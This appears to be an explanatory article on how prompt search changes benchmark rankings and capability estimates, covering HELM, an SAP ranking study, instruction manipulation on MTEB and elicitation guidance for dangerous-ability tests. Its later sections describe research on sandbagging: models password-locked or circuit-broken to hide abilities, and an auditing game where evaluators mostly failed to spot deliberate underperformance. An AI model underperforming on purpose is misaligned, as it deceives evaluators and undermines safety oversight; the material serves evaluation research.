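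The clearest reversal was on GSM8K, where GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead. In the final GSM8K ranking, Qwen3 4B scored 91.9%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 84%, even though both were much stronger than Qwen3 4B on most of the other benchmarks. Aali and colleagues capped responses at fewer than 200 tokens. A cap of that size cut off models that wrote longer responses in Han and Kim's HotpotQA searches, and it may have done the same here, in which case the ranking partly measures how briefly each model writes its solutions.

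### Five models before and after a search

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found much larger changes in rank. The team, mostly from the software company SAP, compared five models released in 2024 but withheld the models' names for confidentiality. They ran TextGrad once for each model on each of eight datasets, with GPT-4o as the optimiser model. Three are public and five come from SAP's own products.

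They compared the rankings before and after the search with Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation. If *C* pairs of models keep their order and *D* pairs reverse it, then for *n* models without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Test questions | Kendall's tau |
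|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 0.11 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 500 | −0.11 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 833 | 0.40 |
| Turning requests into database queries | 56 | 0.00 |
| Sorting requests to a digital assistant | 158 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions about product documentation | 61 | 0.53 |
| Answering questions as a consultant | 74 | −0.40 |
| Extracting data from delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 |
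| Average | | 0.23 |

An average of 0.23 means that roughly 62% of the pairs kept their order. Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that prompt optimisation greatly affects rankings and should be a standard step when a company chooses a model for an application.

Noise alone could produce much of this reshuffling. Suppose that nobody changed the prompts, and the researchers simply measured the same models twice on fresh questions. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation *s*, each measurement adds noise with a standard deviation *e*, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected correlation between the two rankings is

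$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin\left(\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\right)$$

The formula gives 0.59 when the spread between models is twice the noise, and 0.33 when the two are equal. On GSM8K, the five baseline scores ranged from 80.7% to 85.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A single score near 82% on 300 questions has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the original ranking may have been almost entirely due to chance. The formula overstates the problem somewhat, because Sadjoli and colleagues used the same test questions before and after the search, so some of the errors cancel.

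The eight correlations also vary so much that their mean has a standard error of 0.15, which makes anything from about −0.1 to 0.6 plausible. Another problem is that all but two of the query dataset's 56 test questions could also have appeared in the search. Request sorting was the only dataset where the ranking barely changed. The models there started up to 9.5 points apart, and none gained more than 2 points.

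By the same measure, HELM rankings under the standard prompt and under the best prompts have an average correlation of about 0.75 in Aali and colleagues' tables. Their test sets were mostly larger, with 308 to 1,000 questions, and their models ranged more widely in ability. Changing the prompt reorders models of similar ability much more easily than models whose abilities are far apart.

Some of the individual gains in the SAP study are far too large to be noise, but many of these came from the form of the answer:

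- Model B rose from 24.6% to 73.1% on extracting data from delivery notes. In the example that Sadjoli and colleagues print, it had returned empty values under the original prompt.
- Model A rose from 66.4% to 96.8% on OpenbookQA, but it had already scored 97.4% with ordinary worked examples and no search.
- Model D rose from 81.3% to 93.0% on GSM8K. The marking program took the last number in each response as the answer, so it marked "91 trees left after 10 years" as 10. The new prompt told the model to put the final answer at the end.

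These models could already give the right answers, so a company would have been wrong to reject Model B because of its first score. But Sadjoli and colleagues could have found the fault without a separate search for each model, by reading a few wrong answers. They could then have given all five models the same clearer instruction about format. Their study doesn't show how much of the reordering would have remained with that instruction.

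### One prompt for every model or the best prompt for each

Researchers disagree about whether model comparisons should use tuned prompts. Sadjoli and colleagues argue that they should, because companies tune the prompt for whichever model they use and care about the best combination of the two. The model that ranks first with a fixed prompt may lose to another once the prompt is tuned for each.

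HELM used simple, general prompts to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations", according to Aali and colleagues. Many people never tune their prompts, so a model that needs a special prompt is worse for them. A fixed prompt is also cheaper to run and leaves developers fewer choices to exploit.

Both fixed and tuned prompts can distort model rankings. A fixed prompt's format may suit one model and not another. Llama scored 15 points lower on GPQA with HELM's prompt than with the template, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only one point lower. Tuning adds a new source of error, since a model can fall in the ranking because the prompt search failed. If Aali and colleagues had ranked the models on MMLU-Pro by MIPROv2's prompts alone, Llama would have come last by 12 points.

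In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, says that evaluators should always mark every model's answers the same way. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt depends on the purpose. A test of one particular prompt should keep it fixed, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do learns little from a prompt that suits that model badly.

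That distinction settles much of the dispute, because the two sides are asking different questions. A public leaderboard has to serve both kinds of reader. The HELM results suggest a simple compromise, which is to use a shared prompt that sets a clear answer format, asks the model to reason and gives it enough space to do so. This recovers most of the gain from tuning. A company choosing between two or three finalists has more reason to run a separate prompt search for each model, on its own data and with the same budget.

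### Choosing the prompts to choose the winner

*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested how far someone could manipulate a ranking through prompts alone. It studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can find texts with similar meanings. Many also take a short instruction that describes the task. Developers can specify their own instructions on MTEB, the leaderboard for such models.

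The researchers used six small models and 11 datasets. For each dataset, they had three language models write instructions, checked that these were coherent and relevant, and removed near-duplicates. This left 38 to 45 instructions per dataset, averaging eight words each. They then ranked the models across all the datasets under different choices of instruction.

The model bge-small ranked last with the default instructions. It ranked first when Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave it the best instruction for each dataset and gave every other model its worst. The same method put each of the other five models first as well. All the instructions were reasonable descriptions of the task, so a reader who saw only the final table would have had no obvious reason to suspect the ranking.

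This is an upper limit on manipulation because it requires one person to control every model's prompts. That could happen when a company announces a new model and compares it with its rivals, but not on a leaderboard where each developer sets only its own model's prompts. In the milder case, one model gets its best instructions and the others keep their defaults. Under those conditions, bge-large rose from fifth place to third.

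This can happen without cheating, because a developer may report the instruction that worked best during development. The published scores of most of the six models were above the median for reasonable instructions. Other published scores were too low, such as those of the bge models, whose default instructions scored near the bottom of the range on some datasets.

The effect may differ in size for chatbots, since the models tested have at most 0.6 billion weights and cannot reason before they answer. The median variation between instructions was also modest, at 2% to 6% of a model's score, though variation reached 30% to 45% for the bge models on a few datasets. But the effect appeared with only about 40 short instructions to choose from and no search algorithm, and a prompt search chooses among hundreds of candidates.

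Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend testing each model with many prompts and reporting the spread of scores, which makes a lucky or hand-picked prompt easy to see. Aali and colleagues raise the same concern about their own method and suggest that leaderboards could standardise the kinds of prompt allowed or require developers to report their search budgets.

### What a failed search rules out

For safety, how models rank matters less than the most any one of them can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that evaluators need a large sample of tasks only to measure average performance. One real success can show that a model can do something, and an ability that appears only under favourable conditions today may soon be common.

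A successful prompt search can show that a model has a capability, provided that the prompt didn't supply the answer, but a failed search can't show that the model lacks it. Suppose that an optimiser model writes 300 independent prompts and none of them works. If each prompt had a 1% chance of working, the chance that all 300 would fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the prompts this optimiser tends to write would work, but learns nothing about the prompts it never writes.

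Guided search has this limit too. Methods such as OPRO learn from differences between scores, so they need some prompts that work a little better than others. If every prompt scores the same until one exact phrase appears, the scores can't help the method find that phrase.

Prompt searches also miss abilities that are easy to find by other means. With LLaMA-2-70b on GSM8K, for example, the prompt OPRO found scored 21 points lower than a stock phrase with two worked examples.

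### Models trained to hide an ability

Researchers can't normally tell how much of a model's ability a prompt search has missed, because they don't know the model's true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to hide a known ability. Their "password-locked" models answer well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and other people can then try to reach that score without the password.

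Greenblatt and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuning, which means training the model's weights a little further on examples of the task. This worked very well when the examples were good. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a page of code. Training on one type of problem usually recovered hidden performance on the others too.

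Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples came from a weaker model, and performance stayed below the true level however many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no example solutions. It recovered most of the coding ability but failed on competition mathematics when the imitated model was so weak that it hardly ever produced a correct solution to learn from.

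These experiments do not show that fine-tuning beats prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues say their models are a poor test of prompting methods because they made no special effort to make the models resist clever prompts. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares the two more directly, testing two kinds of prompting and a light form of fine-tuning on models that hid their ability in three ways.

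In the first, the prompt gave the model a reason to answer wrongly and told it to do so. The other two used models that Hofstätter and colleagues had built for *The Elicitation Game*. Some were password-locked, and others were "circuit-broken", or trained so that their internal processing is disrupted whenever the password is missing. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the first four rows are for MMLU. Scores are comparable only within a row.

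| Model | How it hides the ability | Five worked examples | Fixed opening for the answer | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | Told to answer wrongly | 15.6 | 30.8 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | Told to answer wrongly | 73.0 | 67.8 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Told to answer wrongly | 51.3 | 42.3 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Told to answer wrongly | 20.0 | 27.8 | 74.5 |
| Mistral, base | Password | 57.8 | 57.0 | 39.2 |
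| Mistral, instruction-trained | Password | 51.4 | 50.3 | 21.5 |
| Mistral, base | Circuit-breaking | 26.8 | 60.8 | 55.2 |
| Mistral, instruction-trained | Circuit-breaking | 28.1 | 25.4 | 34.0 |

Fine-tuning recovered the most in four rows and prompting in the other four, often by a large margin. Llama 3.3 70B scored 16.5% with no help, 20.0% with worked examples and 74.5% after fine-tuning. On the password-locked models, the same five examples recovered 19 and 30 points more than fine-tuning did. The fine-tuning results varied between runs by 5 to 12 points in most rows, which is too little to explain the largest gaps.

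Niyigaba and colleagues' results show that no single prompting method is safe to rely on. Since each method gives a lower bound, an evaluator can try several and take the highest score that reflects real ability. The study used fixed methods, so its results don't show what an automatic search would have found.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators can tell a model that hides its ability from one that doesn't. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to identify which ones. The second team used prompting, read transcripts and measured the models' internal activity, but judged only one of the five correctly. Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden performance. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to the same kind of question recovered all of it.

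But that training sometimes also raised honest models' scores. So a large gain from elicitation, whether by training or by prompt, is not evidence that a model was hiding something. Ordinary models often score far below their ability for harmless reasons, as PaLM 2-L did with an empty prompt.

All these models had been trained or told to hide an ability, and it may be easier or harder to elicit abilities from models that fail for other reasons. Fine-tuning also requires access that outside evaluators often lack. Those who can only send text to a model are limited to prompts, tools and scaffolds.

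### Prompt search in tests for dangerous abilities

The Network's guidance, published in July 2026, lists automatic prompt optimisation as an option. It says evaluators can revise prompts by hand or with a language model, and should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations from the US standards agency. The agency invited comments in January 2026, in an announcement titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

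The guidance warns that too little elicitation underestimates the model, while elicitation that overfits can overestimate it. To prevent overestimation, it recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators examine two to five questions to see how the model behaves, tune the prompt on 70% to 80% of the rest, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The Network calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

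The percentages are a rule of thumb and suit large benchmarks better than small ones. With a 200-question benchmark, they leave 40 to 60 questions for the final score. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error is then 5 to 6 points, which could decide whether the model appears to cross a safety threshold. Running several trials per question reduces the noise in the model's answers but not the noise from having so few questions.

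Under the AI Security Institute's demanding protocol, researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and try to test every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought. They also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts.

The amount of elicitation effort needed depends on who might misuse the model. The Institute uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing power, and companies can do the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, quotes one that lists fine-tuning, groups of cooperating models and "leveraging prompt optimization" among its elicitation methods. The policy bases the resources for elicitation on those the relevant attackers would have. The graders gave this part 75% and asked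 for more detail about those resources.

By that standard, evaluators have little excuse to leave out automatic search on tests with short, easily marked answers. The most expensive search in Aali and colleagues' study cost less than $10, which almost any attacker could afford. Search is harder to justify on long tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, because every candidate prompt requires many slow and expensive runs. The same money may be better spent on improving the scaffold or making more attempts.

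Evaluators should also make simpler checks before running a search. On the HELM benchmarks, reasoning and a clear format gave nearly the whole gain, and a search that starts from a faulty prompt can end with a faulty prompt, as GEPA did on GSM8K. An evaluator should first read some failed responses, repair the format, remove length limits that cut off answers, and try worked examples. If a search then adds many more points, someone has to check the winning prompt for facts or marking rules that a real attacker would not have.

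### What to report with a searched score

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't say how the model was elicited is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites findings by the evaluator METR that the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version on some agent tasks. Readers need at least the following details about a score that comes from prompt search.

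| Detail | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | The exact starting text and how the researchers chose it | Swapping two fields in GEPA's seed prompt moved Qwen3-4B from 24% to 86% on GSM8K |
| Budget | The optimiser model, the number of prompts tried, the number of answers scored and the number of complete runs | A failed search with 16 prompts means much less than one with 1,600, and one run can miss what another finds |
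| Splits | The number of training, validation and test questions, and which set decided the winner | The best score on 16 validation questions can be mostly luck |
| Baseline | The full baseline prompt, and the score with a clear format and a plain request to reason | Most of the gain on HELM came from these two changes |
| Final prompt | Every word, including system messages and worked examples | Readers can look for benchmark rules and test the prompt elsewhere |

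The Network also recommends recording the model's version, the company that served it, the reasoning effort and the marking rules, and keeping the full responses. These records help researchers separate the effect of a prompt from the effect of a change in the service. They also let other researchers re-mark the old responses with a different rule.

Sadjoli and colleagues could not name the models in their SAP study, so nobody else can repeat the comparison, as they acknowledge. Their table of scores also repeats the GSM8K figures in three of the four MMLU columns, so readers can't use it to check the MMLU ranking.

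Publishing the full prompt is riskier in tests for dangerous abilities, because an attacker could use it to draw out the same abilities. Evaluators can instead publish the search budget, the data splits and the scores, and share the prompt only with other evaluators who need to check the result.
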